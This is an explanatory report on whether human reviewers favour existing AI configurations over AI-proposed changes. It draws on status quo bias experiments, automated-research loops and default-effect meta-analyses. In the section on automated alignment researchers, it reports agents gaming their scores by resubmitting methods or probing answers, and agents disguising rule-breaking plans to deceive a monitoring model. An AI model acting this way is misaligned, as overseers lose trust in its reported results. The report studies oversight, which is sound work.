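# Status quo bias in human approval of AI-proposed changes to AI systems

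## What does it mean for a reviewer to defer to the current configuration?

Status quo bias is a tendency to favour an option because it is already in place, more strongly than the evidence, the expense and effort of switching, and the risk of change justify. Economists and psychologists have studied it since the 1980s in choices about investments, insurance and jobs. The same question now arises in maintaining AI systems, where developers let AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks) suggest changes to code, instructions and settings, while a person decides which ones take effect. If that person rejects improvements merely because something else is already running, the system stays worse than it could be, quite possibly without anyone noticing. No published experiment appears to have isolated this effect in reviews of AI-proposed changes, so much of the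 evidence is indirect and comes from related settings.

### A prompt, a proposal and a person who decides

A configuration is everything adjustable that determines how an AI system is built or behaves: code, training data and settings, thresholds, written rules of conduct, and prompts, which are the texts a model receives along with a user's request. The current configuration, or status quo, is the version in use when a change is proposed. The reviewer is the person who decides whether the change takes effect. A proposed code change usually arrives as a pull request, a set of edits that the team merges if the reviewer accepts them.

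The running example is an online shop whose customer-support assistant uses a language model. Before every conversation, the model receives a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. One line tells it to ask a clarifying question before it answers. An AI agent reads the logs, decides that the assistant asks too many questions, and proposes a new system prompt without that line. On a test set of 500 old customer queries, the current prompt yields 410 good answers and the proposed one yields 425. A reviewer at the shop has to decide whether to approve the change.

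The shop is invented, but most of the rest is real. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the prompt as an agent's "core behavioral prior", roughly its starting disposition towards any task, and treats automatic prompt revision as one of the most accessible ways to improve an agent. *SePO* (2026) describes an agent instructed to propose edits to the current system prompt and to look closely at cases where the old prompt succeeded and the new one failed. In *SAGE* (2026), four specialised agents divide the work of analysing errors and drafting better prompts to improve task accuracy.

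The test score is only evidence about whether the new prompt is better. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a support assistant for users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. The team tested a prompt change meant to stop the assistant from asking needless questions, using 288 questions drawn from real traffic. The assistant asked fewer needless questions, but it also failed more often to ask when it lacked information. Although good changes outnumbered bad ones by about four to one, the team concluded that an expert had to weigh the trade-off before deployment. The team also reran the unchanged configuration, and about a quarter of the individual responses came out differently. Because of this noise, a gain of 15 answers in 500 may mean less than it seems to.

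So "better" here means better in use, for the purposes the shop actually has, whatever the test set shows.

### Two ways to be wrong

With that meaning fixed, the reviewer's decision can turn out in four ways.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **New prompt is better** | Right approval: customers get the better assistant | Wrong rejection: the shop keeps the worse prompt |
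| **New prompt is worse** | Wrong approval: the shop replaces a better prompt with a worse one | Right rejection: the shop avoids a loss |

There is also the proposal that nobody ever decides on, which ends up in one column or the other depending on the shop's rules.

Wrong approvals are easy to document. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one from April 2026. The company added a line to its coding assistant's system prompt that capped the length of the assistant's messages (the post does not mention an AI proposer). Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and the line went live on April 16. Engineers then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. They removed the line on April 20.

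That error came to light because users complained about quality, over this change and two unrelated ones, and the complaints led to an investigation. Customers can't complain about the absence of a prompt that the shop never used. After a wrong rejection, the proposal is closed and the system works as well as it did before, so an organisation that learns only from incidents will learn mostly about its wrong approvals.

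Neither error is a bias in itself. The reviewer who rejects the better prompt makes an error in the table's sense, but may have made a sensible decision on thin evidence. Justified caution means keeping the current configuration because the expected drawbacks of changing it outweigh the expected benefits, judged by what the reviewer can know at the time. Whether caution is justified depends on a break-even probability, the chance of improvement above which approval does more good than harm on average. Status quo bias means that the reviewer rejected the prompt because it was not the one already running, and would have approved it if it had been.

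Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) made that claim testable in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. Some of their participants read that they had inherited a sum of money and had to choose among four investments. Others read the same four descriptions, but were told that much of the inheritance was already invested in one of them. Across their scenarios, options gained support when the wording made them the status quo, and *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication, found the effect in three of the four scenarios it repeated. A similar experiment at the shop, called a label-swap experiment, would show some reviewers prompt A as current and prompt B as the proposal, and show other reviewers the reverse, with identical scores and descriptions. If reviewers choose A more often when it is labeled "current", the label is affecting their decisions.

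### What happens if the reviewer does nothing

Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe the status quo alternative as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision". That phrase covers two defaults that usually go together but don't have to. One is the default configuration, here the prompt already running. The other is the procedural default, which is what happens to the proposal if the reviewer does nothing or takes the easiest action.

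Suppose the shop's rule is "hold unless approved". If the reviewer is on holiday when the agent proposes a new prompt, the proposal sits in a queue and the old prompt stays. If the rule is instead "adopt unless blocked", with a 48-hour window, customers are talking to an assistant with the new prompt on the third day. The reviewer has formed no opinion of the new prompt in either case.

A cautious operator would naturally keep the current configuration until someone approves a change. In *AskALCF*, an expert must approve changes to the assistant's documentation before they reach the deployed system, and when experts check the system's diagnoses of its own failures, an unanswered item counts as uncertain, never as agreement. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for food delivery whose new versions come from a largely automatic training loop. A candidate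 replaces the deployed version only if it scores at least as well on the offline evaluation, an online comparison confirms the result, and a person approves. The scoring requirement is lenient towards new versions, since a tie is enough, but the procedure still favours the deployed version, which stays unless all three conditions are met.

Defaults can also favour something new. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long its coding assistant reasons, from high to medium. It later added notices and a selector so that users would know they could change it back. Most kept medium, but the company reversed the decision after complaints. The users who kept medium were staying with a new default rather than the old setting, some no doubt because medium suited them.

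*Status-quo and omission biases* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) reports experiments that separate attachment to the status quo from a preference for not acting. In the ordinary version of a choice, A is in place and a participant must act to get B. In the altered version, B will replace A unless the participant objects, so someone attached to the status quo should object, while someone who prefers not to act should let B happen. Participants generally favoured whichever option followed from inaction, even when inaction brought change. The current option still had an edge when both choices required a keypress, so some preference for the status quo remained. The participants were students choosing between imaginary loan schemes, library rules and the like, so the results don't establish what an engineer will do. The same distinction applies to reviewers, though. Under "hold unless approved", a reviewer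 who prefers the old prompt and a reviewer who dislikes acting produce the same record. Under "adopt unless blocked", the first would block the change and the second would let it through.

Ritov and Baron suggest that requiring a decision either way would be more neutral. At the shop, the reviewer would have to press "keep" or "replace", and not responding would count as neither.

### Other reasons for saying no

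Under its usual rule, the shop holds a proposed change unless a reviewer approves it. If the old prompt stays in place, the reviewer's attachment to the current configuration is one possible explanation, but at least four others would produce the same result.

A reviewer may reject a change because they distrust its author. An AI-authorship penalty is a lower rating or acceptance rate for the same work because an AI is said to have produced it. For example, a reviewer might decline a new prompt because an agent wrote it, but accept the identical text from a colleague. A reviewer with only status quo bias would decline it from either. If an agent also wrote the current prompt, distrust of AI work counts against both versions and gives the reviewer no reason to favor the current one.

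The reviewer may instead keep the current configuration for fear of causing harm by approving a change. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. Suppose both the old and new prompts might lead the assistant to give a customer the wrong refund deadline. If the reviewer approves the new prompt and it produces this mistake, the mistake feels like the reviewer's own. If the old prompt produces it, it feels like something that was already happening. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, varied the status quo and the act separately and found that people always considered an act that led to the worse outcome to be worse than an omission that led to the same outcome.

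In a scenario from the earlier study by Ritov and Baron, an investment manager asks Frank whether he objects to a switch of shares. He does not object, and ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had. Henry is asked the same question, objects, keeps his old shares and loses out by the same amount. Twenty students ranked how bad each man would feel, and on average they expected Henry to feel worse, although he had preserved the status quo. If the shop adopted changes unless a reviewer blocked them, a reviewer who blocked a good prompt would be in Henry's position. Omission bias would then favour letting the new prompt through.

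A more ordinary explanation is that the reviewer had no time. If forty proposals are waiting and this one needs an hour of reading, it may expire unread. The reviewer has then made no judgement about the prompt that could be biased, though the customers are no better off. A shortage of time doesn't always work against change, however. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI coding agents. As they gained experience, reviews took longer to arrive and comments on individual lines fell by 22%, yet approvals rose. The paper's interpretation is that growing workload had made approval a reflex. A hurried reviewer may approve proposals as readily as leave them unread, and which is easier depends partly on the procedural default.

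Finally, switching may take work. The shop has to rerun its checks on the new prompt, warn the support staff, and watch the first few days of conversations. This work can grow after a bad experience. Following the episode with the length limits, Anthropic said it would run a broad suite of evaluations on every system prompt change to its coding assistant, and add trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might trade off against the model's intelligence. If switching takes two working days and the new prompt would save the shop an hour a month, the reviewer is right to keep the current one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser list such transition costs among the rational grounds for keeping the status quo, together with uncertainty about the alternative and the effort of analysing it.

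Switching costs also complicate the label swap, because exchanging the labels changes which prompt carries the cost of switching. Even an unbiased reviewer might then reverse the decision. This is why participants in the inheritance experiment read that taxes and broker's commissions were insignificant. Evidence creates a similar problem, since a prompt that has run for six months has a track record, and a reviewer who hears "current" may reasonably infer that somebody once chose it for a reason. A preference for the current prompt becomes hard to justify only when the experimenter removes these differences or tells every reviewer the same thing about them.

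### Why a low acceptance rate proves none of this

Suppose the shop looks back over a year and finds that its reviewer accepted 20 of the agent's 100 proposals. That looks like stubbornness. Write *q* for the share of proposals that really were better, *a* for the share of the better ones that the reviewer approved, and *b* for the share of the worse ones that the reviewer approved. Then

acceptance rate = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

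If only 20 of the 100 proposals were improvements, a flawless reviewer (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) would accept exactly 20. At another organization, a much stronger agent makes 100 proposals, 80 of which are improvements. The reviewer there rejects half of the improvements and all of the rest, and so accepts 40. The second reviewer accepts twice as many proposals as the first but wrongly rejects 40, while the first wrongly rejects none. The acceptance rate in the log is not enough to determine *a*, *b* and the share of proposals that are improvements, so it can't be used alone to calculate 1 − *a*, the fraction of improvements that a reviewer rejects.

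*AskALCF* reports a low acceptance rate that could easily be mistaken for conservatism, although the review left little room for deference. Jiang and colleagues maintain an AI assistant and a pipeline that diagnoses why its answers fail. They tested twelve substantive changes to the pipeline, all proposed by human reviewers, and accepted three. To pass, a change had to improve one set of cases and leave another set unaffected, both named in advance. Most of the nine rejected changes were attempts to alter the verdict of an AI judge inside the pipeline without giving it new evidence. The standard had to be strict because even an edit that preserved a prompt's meaning altered 9 of 171 results in one run and 11 in another.

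Even if the shop knew the value of *a*, it would not know the cause. If it somehow established that its reviewer had rejected half of the real improvements, attachment to the old prompt could explain the rejections, but so could any of the four other causes or a test set too noisy for anyone to tell good proposals from bad.

A high acceptance rate is no more informative. In *Habituation at the Gate*, reviewers' approval of agents' pull requests rose by 14.5 percentage points from the least to the most experienced tenth of their reviews, while the median size of the pull requests stayed flat. Approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same period. Size is a crude measure of difficulty, and the agents' work may have improved in ways it doesn't capture. Still, the same reviewers would look wary of change if their approval rate were measured at the start of that record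 and lenient if it were measured at the end.

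## Who approves AI-proposed changes to AI systems today, and by what rule?

In some of the systems that generate the most proposals, no person reviews individual changes. A score or another model determines which are accepted, so the acceptance rate doesn't describe a human reviewer. In other systems, a regulator approves a whole class of changes in advance, or an engineer reads each one. These arrangements differ in how much room they leave for status quo bias and in what happens when nobody acts.

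### A score decides

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding employee of OpenAI, released *autoresearch* in March 2026. It gives an AI agent one file of training code for a small language model to experiment with. The agent edits the file, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and checks how well the result predicts text it did not train on. It keeps the edit if the score has improved and discards it otherwise, then tries another. It can run about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred overnight.

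The person writes the instructions, a plain text file that the agent reads before it starts. The agent may not edit the separate file that holds the data preparation and the scoring, so it can't raise its score by changing the test.

If nobody acts, higher-scoring edits accumulate. A rule like this has almost no bias toward the current code. Noise aside, it keeps whichever version scores better, regardless of which one is current. The current version has an advantage only in a tie, because an edit has to improve the score to stay.

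The reported results mostly hold up. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, and that applying them to a larger model cut its training time by 11%. Karpathy's own record of the cut in training time is in the *Leaderboard* for nanochat, his project for training small language models. The leaderboard tracks how long it takes to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on fixed hardware. On March 9, 2026, the time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a cut of 10.9%, and Karpathy credits all the improvements in that version to a private copy of autoresearch.

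The count of 700 is harder to reconcile with the public tool, which would run only about 576 experiments in 48 hours. The private copy may have run faster or on several machines. Karpathy later wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site, that he had changed the instructions to point the agent at another project for ideas, and that a second round had then cut the time to 1.65 hours. These are one developer's reports about his own project. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counts the nanochat speed-ups among its anecdotal evidence.

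Taken at face value, 20 accepted changes out of 700 is an acceptance rate of about 3%. The rate is low because most of the edits failed to improve the score.

The score doesn't cover everything that matters, though. One commenter on Hacker News asked how anyone could tell from five-minute runs whether a change would hurt a model's quality after longer training. Another complained that people were using such loops to improve a useless benchmark while making the code worse in other ways.

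There is also some evidence that agents accumulate harmful changes. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on a similar contest to train a model in as few steps as possible, then removed components from the resulting recipes one at a time to see which ones mattered. One especially thorough round, which also retuned some settings, cut the record by about 20 steps because some components of the current configuration had been doing harm. A loop that tests only new edits doesn't recheck old ones, so even a rule that doesn't favor the status quo can end up protecting parts of it.

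Autoresearch also leaves the final decision about nanochat to a person. The agent works on a separate branch of the code, according to Karpathy's launch post, which Garry's List reproduces. A contributor who achieves a faster time on the leaderboard can then open a pull request. The maintainers weigh the speedup against whether the change is too convoluted or esoteric, and whether it works for more than one model size.

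Karpathy also used this kind of judgement on the March record. The new version averaged 0.2690 over five runs, comfortably above GPT-2's 0.2565, so he could have shortened the training further. He chose not to because the new version was only just ahead of the previous record on a second measure. He thought a slightly shorter run would probably have worked but wasn't worth the trouble.

The project has two procedural defaults. Edits enter the experimental branch automatically when the score improves, but they stay out of nanochat until someone merges them, however good the code on the branch becomes.

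### Another model decides

Anthropic has published two studies of what it calls automated alignment researchers, agents that look for ways to train models to behave as their developers intend. In the more recent study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten failings in small open models, such as deception and going along with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents at a time worked on the same failing for up to 48 hours.

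Here a model must approve each proposal before it runs. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, first writes a short paper describing its method. A monitor running the same model reads the code and approves it only if the method uses no benchmark data, doesn't copy the behaviour of the agent or another leading model, and doesn't use a larger model to generate training data. Another monitor compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if they differ in any way that matters. Approval covers only the exact code reviewed, so the agent needs new approval after any edit. The scoring program won't score unapproved code.

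The approved method then trains the small model for about 30 minutes, and the scoring program tests the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculates how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

closed gap = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which for *n* benchmarks is the *n*th root of their product. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks scores about 43%. One that closes 90%, 90% and 0% scores zero, even though its ordinary average is higher (60% versus 50%). This discourages an agent from neglecting one benchmark to do well on the others.

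The shop's old rule, "hold unless approved", applies here too, but methods don't wait for a human reviewer to become available. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all the runs, far more than a person could check by rerunning them. The monitors enforce the researchers' rules, and the score determines whether a method is an improvement. Some of those rules could well exclude better methods. For instance, training data from a larger model might help, but the researchers wanted to know what the agents could achieve without a stronger teacher, so rejecting a method that uses such data isn't evidence of attachment to the old model.

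The scoring program also disqualifies methods that damage a model's general abilities, which it checks with tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. A method fails if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the original's on any of the three tests. If the model seems to have got a little worse but the intervals overlap, the method passes, so this check favours the change when the evidence is uncertain. Anthropic acknowledges that accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured.

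Agents can also try to deceive a model that reviews their work. When the researchers later had Claude check the agents' records for cheating, it confirmed 39 cases among the 1,601 methods. In most, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, the agent had tried to mislead the reviewing model by disguising a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best for a failing came from these 39 cases. They add that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, which makes the result less reassuring about agents that try harder.

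### What people still decide

In both studies, people made the most important decisions before the agents started. The first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), concerned how well a strong model can learn from a weaker model's imperfect labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose the problem, the two models, the data and the scoring rule. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than the weaker model, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

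The researchers also gave each of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction. The agents then ran their own experiments, shared what they found, and sent predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. They didn't need approval to try an idea. Their best method scored 0.97 after five days, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning earlier methods.

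Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that people judged the agents' results and disqualified entries that gamed the task. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to find out which answer was correct. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. The reviewers were right to reject these entries, even though a log would show them turning down proposals with excellent scores.

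The team also had to choose what to try on a real product model. They tested one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, while Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, well short of the best. They suspect that how they applied it was partly at fault. Still, a high score on small models had not been enough to show that the change was better in use. A production team would also want to know things the score doesn't measure, such as whether the method uses the hardware efficiently and fits the existing infrastructure.

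The agents could invent and test methods indefinitely without altering any model that customers use. The training recipe for those models stayed the same unless somebody picked an idea and applied it.

In the April study, agents progressed much faster when they started in different directions. By August, people's ideas seemed to matter less. Chen and colleagues found similar results in 30 runs that began with an experienced safety researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own. They describe a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

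In the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 also tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's training for good behaviour. After about 60 hours, its best attempt had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released Opus 4.8, which went through the company's full training, closed 72%. The comparison covers only the ten failings in the study. Anthropic's existing training recipe scored higher, so the result does not suggest that the company turned down a better proposal.

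### A regulator decides in advance

People can also approve changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI, through predetermined change control plans. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan with the application to sell the device. If it authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application for each one.

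The FDA released final guidance on these plans on December 4, 2024 (Ropes & Gray, 2024), and the current version dates from August 2025. The guidance also sets out when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

So the effect of inaction depends on who doesn't act and whether the plan covers the change. A covered change can go ahead without further FDA action, but the manufacturer still has to develop and test it as promised. If a change needs a new submission, the current version stays on the market until the FDA has reviewed that submission.

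None of this depends on an AI having proposed the change, so the guidance is evidence about a way of giving approval, not about how people treat AI proposals. The shop could still use the same approach. It might let its agent reword the instructions about delivery times whenever the new wording scores at least as well on the 500 test queries and leaves every answer about refunds unchanged. Those changes would take effect at once, and all others, including removing the line about clarifying questions, would still go to the reviewer.

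That would leave the reviewer fewer occasions to prefer an old prompt because it is old. But a reviewer attached to the current configuration may still draw the limits so narrowly that hardly any change qualifies. This would be hard to spot, since the agent's proposals outside those limits would look like ordinary cases for review.

### A person signs off

A reviewer's bias can have the most effect under full sign-off, where a person must approve every change. Nanochat's maintainers merge or decline each submission, and experts accept or decline new documentation for the supercomputing assistant in *AskALCF*. In both cases, if the reviewers do nothing, the old version stays.

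It is much harder to say how the large AI companies handle their own systems. They publish self-reported figures on how much work AI now does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the September figures.

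OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while "people still set our research priorities". The technology news site Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that a person had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

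These figures don't measure how often reviewers accept an AI's proposals. If a company merges 1,000 code changes of equal size in a month and an AI wrote 800 of them, the AI's share of merged code is 80% whether reviewers rejected 50 of its other proposals or 5,000. The share is also the same whether a person read every line or an automatic check approved the code. Some of that code may have nothing to do with how an AI system behaves. OpenAI's figure about intervention has a similar limit, because helping an agent finish a task is different from rejecting what it produced.

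No laboratory appears to publish how many AI-proposed changes its staff reject, or why. Karpathy's guidelines for nanochat list reasons for declining a change but give no count. The *AskALCF* team published both, but for changes proposed by people. Automated research has good records of rejected AI proposals, and Wen and colleagues note that their agents record every negative result and dead end. But most of those ideas failed on their scores, so no person had to choose between the old version and the new one.

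## How strongly does a default sway choices in experiments?

Without rejection records from AI laboratories, the best measurements of a default's effect come from experiments on other choices, such as investments, budgets and jobs. These experiments are indirect evidence about reviewers of AI systems, but unlike an approval log, they show what similar people choose when no option is presented as the status quo.

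### The same question with and without a status quo

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree, during economics classes at Boston University and Harvard. The students had 20 to 25 minutes to complete it and were not paid. In each question, they made a decision as an individual, a manager or a government official.

Most questions had a neutral version and several status quo versions. In the inheritance question described earlier, the neutral version mentioned no existing investment, while each of the four investments was the existing one in a different status quo version. Some students therefore saw a given option as the current investment, others saw it as an alternative to the current one, and those with the neutral version saw it on equal terms with the rest. Nobody answered two versions of the same question.

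The neutral version, which labels no option as current, supplies a baseline. If 60% of people keep an option when it is current, it may be the best option, and the label may have had no effect. The label has helped the option only if fewer people choose it in the neutral version. The baseline also separates a boost for the current option from a penalty on its rivals. Comparing two status quo versions shows only the combined effect.

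Here are some of the results for questions with four options:

| Option | Chosen when it was current | Chosen in the neutral version | Chosen when another option was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road-safety budget: 70% to cars, 30% to highways | 52% | 18% | 16% |
| Red car | 53% | 22% | 15% |
| College job on the East Coast | 65% | 52% | 29% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Shares in a high-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |

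Four of these five rows run in the expected order, as do 17 of the 24 four-option cases overall. The individual percentages are imprecise, because often only 20 to 50 students saw an option in a given position. Across all the questions, 31 of 54 comparisons were statistically significant at a lenient 10% threshold.

To summarise the pattern, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two lines to the pooled answers:

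share choosing an option when it is current = 0.17 + 0.83 × its neutral share

share choosing it when another option is current = 0.83 × its neutral share

This amounts to 17% of the people who would have chosen something else switching to the current option because it is current. If the shop's reviewers behaved like these students, and would split evenly between two prompts when neither was labeled as current, about 59% would keep whichever prompt was running. If 80% would prefer the new prompt without the labels, 66% would approve it. The label therefore adds the most support to options that few people would otherwise choose, and it rarely overturns a strong preference.

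A flaw in the design may inflate these numbers. The status quo versions always listed the current option first, while the neutral versions shuffled the order, so some of the boost may come from being listed first.

In one of two further questions that asked for a quantity, students acted as a water commissioner during a drought and divided water between a town and its farmers. All of them received the same information about demand, but some read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet, while others read 200,000 or 300,000. Their average allocations to the town were 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet, respectively. The previous figure influenced the new allocations but did not determine them. The current value of a numerical threshold in an AI system might influence an engineer adjusting it in the same way.

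In the other question, students said what difference in rent would make their firm move offices if the new landlord paid all the moving costs. Students whose firm occupied the worse building would pay more for the better one, on average by 10% of the higher rent. Students whose firm occupied the better building wanted a 22% rent cut to move to the worse one. Without any bias, the two percentages should have been nearly equal.

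In all of these questions the experimenters chose the status quo. In an exercise about leasing aircraft, people set it themselves. Students chose a fleet for one year after reading an economic forecast, then chose again for the next year after reading the opposite forecast. They could change fleets at no cost. In the cleanest version, 87% chose a large fleet when the good forecast came first, but only 66% did when it followed a bad year in which many had leased a small one. Other versions gave weaker results, and in one the differences were slightly in the direction opposite to status quo bias.

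When the experimenters explained the findings afterwards, most students accepted that defaults sway people in general but doubted that they themselves would be swayed. Asking reviewers whether they favor the current prompt is therefore unlikely to reveal much about whether they do.

### Health plans and pensions

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked for the effect in real decisions. In 1986 about 9,200 Harvard employees belonged to one of eight health plans. Only around 3% changed plan in a typical year, but that alone doesn't prove status quo bias, because people who like their plan have no reason to change. The researchers therefore used new employees, who had no existing plan to keep, as the equivalent of the neutral version.

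Blue Cross/Blue Shield was the dominant plan in 1980. Among employees aged 32 to 41, 33% of those who had enrolled before 1980 chose it, compared with 12% of those who first enrolled in 1985 or 1986. Among those aged 52 to 61, the figures were 50% and 25%. For the earlier enrollees' choices to resemble the newcomers', roughly ten times as many people would have had to switch plans each year.

This is good evidence of persistence but weaker evidence of bias, because someone who has seen the same doctor for ten years loses something by moving to a plan that restricts the choice of doctor, and the newcomers had no such relationship to protect. The response to a new Blue Cross plan fits that explanation. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version that kept the free choice of doctor, 466 people, about 5% of all enrollees, moved to it in a single year.

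The pension data avoid that problem but show less. University staff across the United States divided their contributions between a bond fund and a share fund, and could change the split for future contributions every year at no cost. Only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so, after an average of 12 years, and just one in three thought their original split had been an informed choice. But in most age groups, new members divided their money much as old members did. Even if members had no reason for keeping their split, that doesn't show they would have chosen a different one if they were starting again.

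### A replication with a missing colour

In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, a preregistered replication, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) addressed several weaknesses of the original experiment. They recruited 311 Americans online, and another 316 a year later. They assigned versions at random and shuffled the order of the options, so being listed first can't explain their results. They estimated that the original experiment had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported.

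The effect was strongest for the road-safety budget. In both rounds, the odds that a participant chose a given split were at least about 2.5 times as high when that split was the current one as when another split was current. The job and investment questions showed smaller or less consistent effects in the same direction. For car colour, the replication found no consistent bias, although the original study had found a clear one for every option.

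Xiao and colleagues couldn't test why the effect was missing, but they offer several explanations: people know which colours they like, the dealer in the story had offered the existing colour only two days earlier, and changing it meant only telling the dealer and carried no risk. A budget question gives participants no strong preference, and the existing split may look carefully worked out. If that is right, the shop's reviewer is likely to favour the current prompt most when the test results are hard to interpret.

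The replication may have strengthened the effect by drawing attention to the current option. Participants who saw a status quo version had to identify that option correctly before they could choose.

### What happens when people don't choose

A larger body of research varies the procedural default, which is what happens if a person does nothing. Under an opt-in arrangement, a person becomes an organ donor or joins a pension scheme only by asking to, while under an opt-out arrangement this happens unless the person objects. Opt-in corresponds to the shop's "hold unless approved" and opt-out to its "adopt unless blocked".

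*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In studies with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points. If the same 27-point increase applied at the shop, and 40% of proposed prompts went live under "hold unless approved", about 67% would go live under "adopt unless blocked".

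Effects varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed none and two showed the reverse. Real differences between studies, rather than sampling error, accounted for 98% of the variation. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and apparently smaller ones on environmental choices. They also had larger effects when people were likely to see the default as a recommendation or as what they already had. After accounting for these factors, 92% of the remaining variation still came from real differences between studies, so nobody could use the average to predict the effect in a new setting such as code review.

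The two significant reversals and most of the null results would be easy to miss if researchers published only their successes. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for selective publication by looking for gaps in the pattern of published results. They estimated that eight studies were missing and that these would have had larger effects than average. Including them would raise the estimate to 0.80. They warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

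### The dispute over nudges

That warning became more important in 2022, when researchers disagreed about the evidence for nudges, which change how a choice is presented without changing the options. Defaults are one kind of nudge, and reminders and clearer labels are others. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues had combined 447 results and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and found an average of 0.04. Their method averages over many models of how studies that find no effect go unpublished, giving most weight to the models that best predict the data.

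The headline conclusion is much firmer than the evidence on nudges that change the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults. The estimated effect for this group fell from 0.58 to 0.12, but the uncertainty ran from 0 to 0.43, and the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one. When the researchers kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. Of the three kinds of nudge they compared, only those that provide information showed strong evidence against an average effect. Among subject areas, the evidence against an average effect was strongest for financial choices.

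Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, objected to both averages. The largest effect on food choices in the data came from a cafeteria whose customers ate more pasta when it served bigger portions. The smallest came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes separately. Averaging the two wouldn't help a restaurant predict the effect of either change. They also pointed out that publication bias can work in the opposite direction, since researchers may not bother to run or publish studies of defaults when everyone already knows that defaults work. That would fit the gap Jachimowicz and colleagues found. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier's team agreed that variation between studies was an important issue and noted that others had raised it as soon as the commentaries appeared.

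Researchers still disagree about the average effect of nudges. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a reanalysis, points out that 91% of the published effects are positive. Corrections for publication bias produce an average near zero partly by assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically, which implies that many harmful nudges went unpublished. If most nudges do little and a few do a lot, the published record would look much the same with hardly any results missing, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

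In the same reanalysis, the positive true effects average 0.26 under Maier and colleagues' model. That average is weak evidence that nudges tend to work. If true effects were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, nudges would be as likely to backfire as to work, but the positive effects would still average 0.24.

In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) corrected for publication bias in another group of studies and found no evidence of an effect. Bartoš worked on both this paper and the 2022 reanalysis, so the two aren't fully independent. The paper also covers environmental choices, where Jachimowicz and colleagues found defaults weakest.

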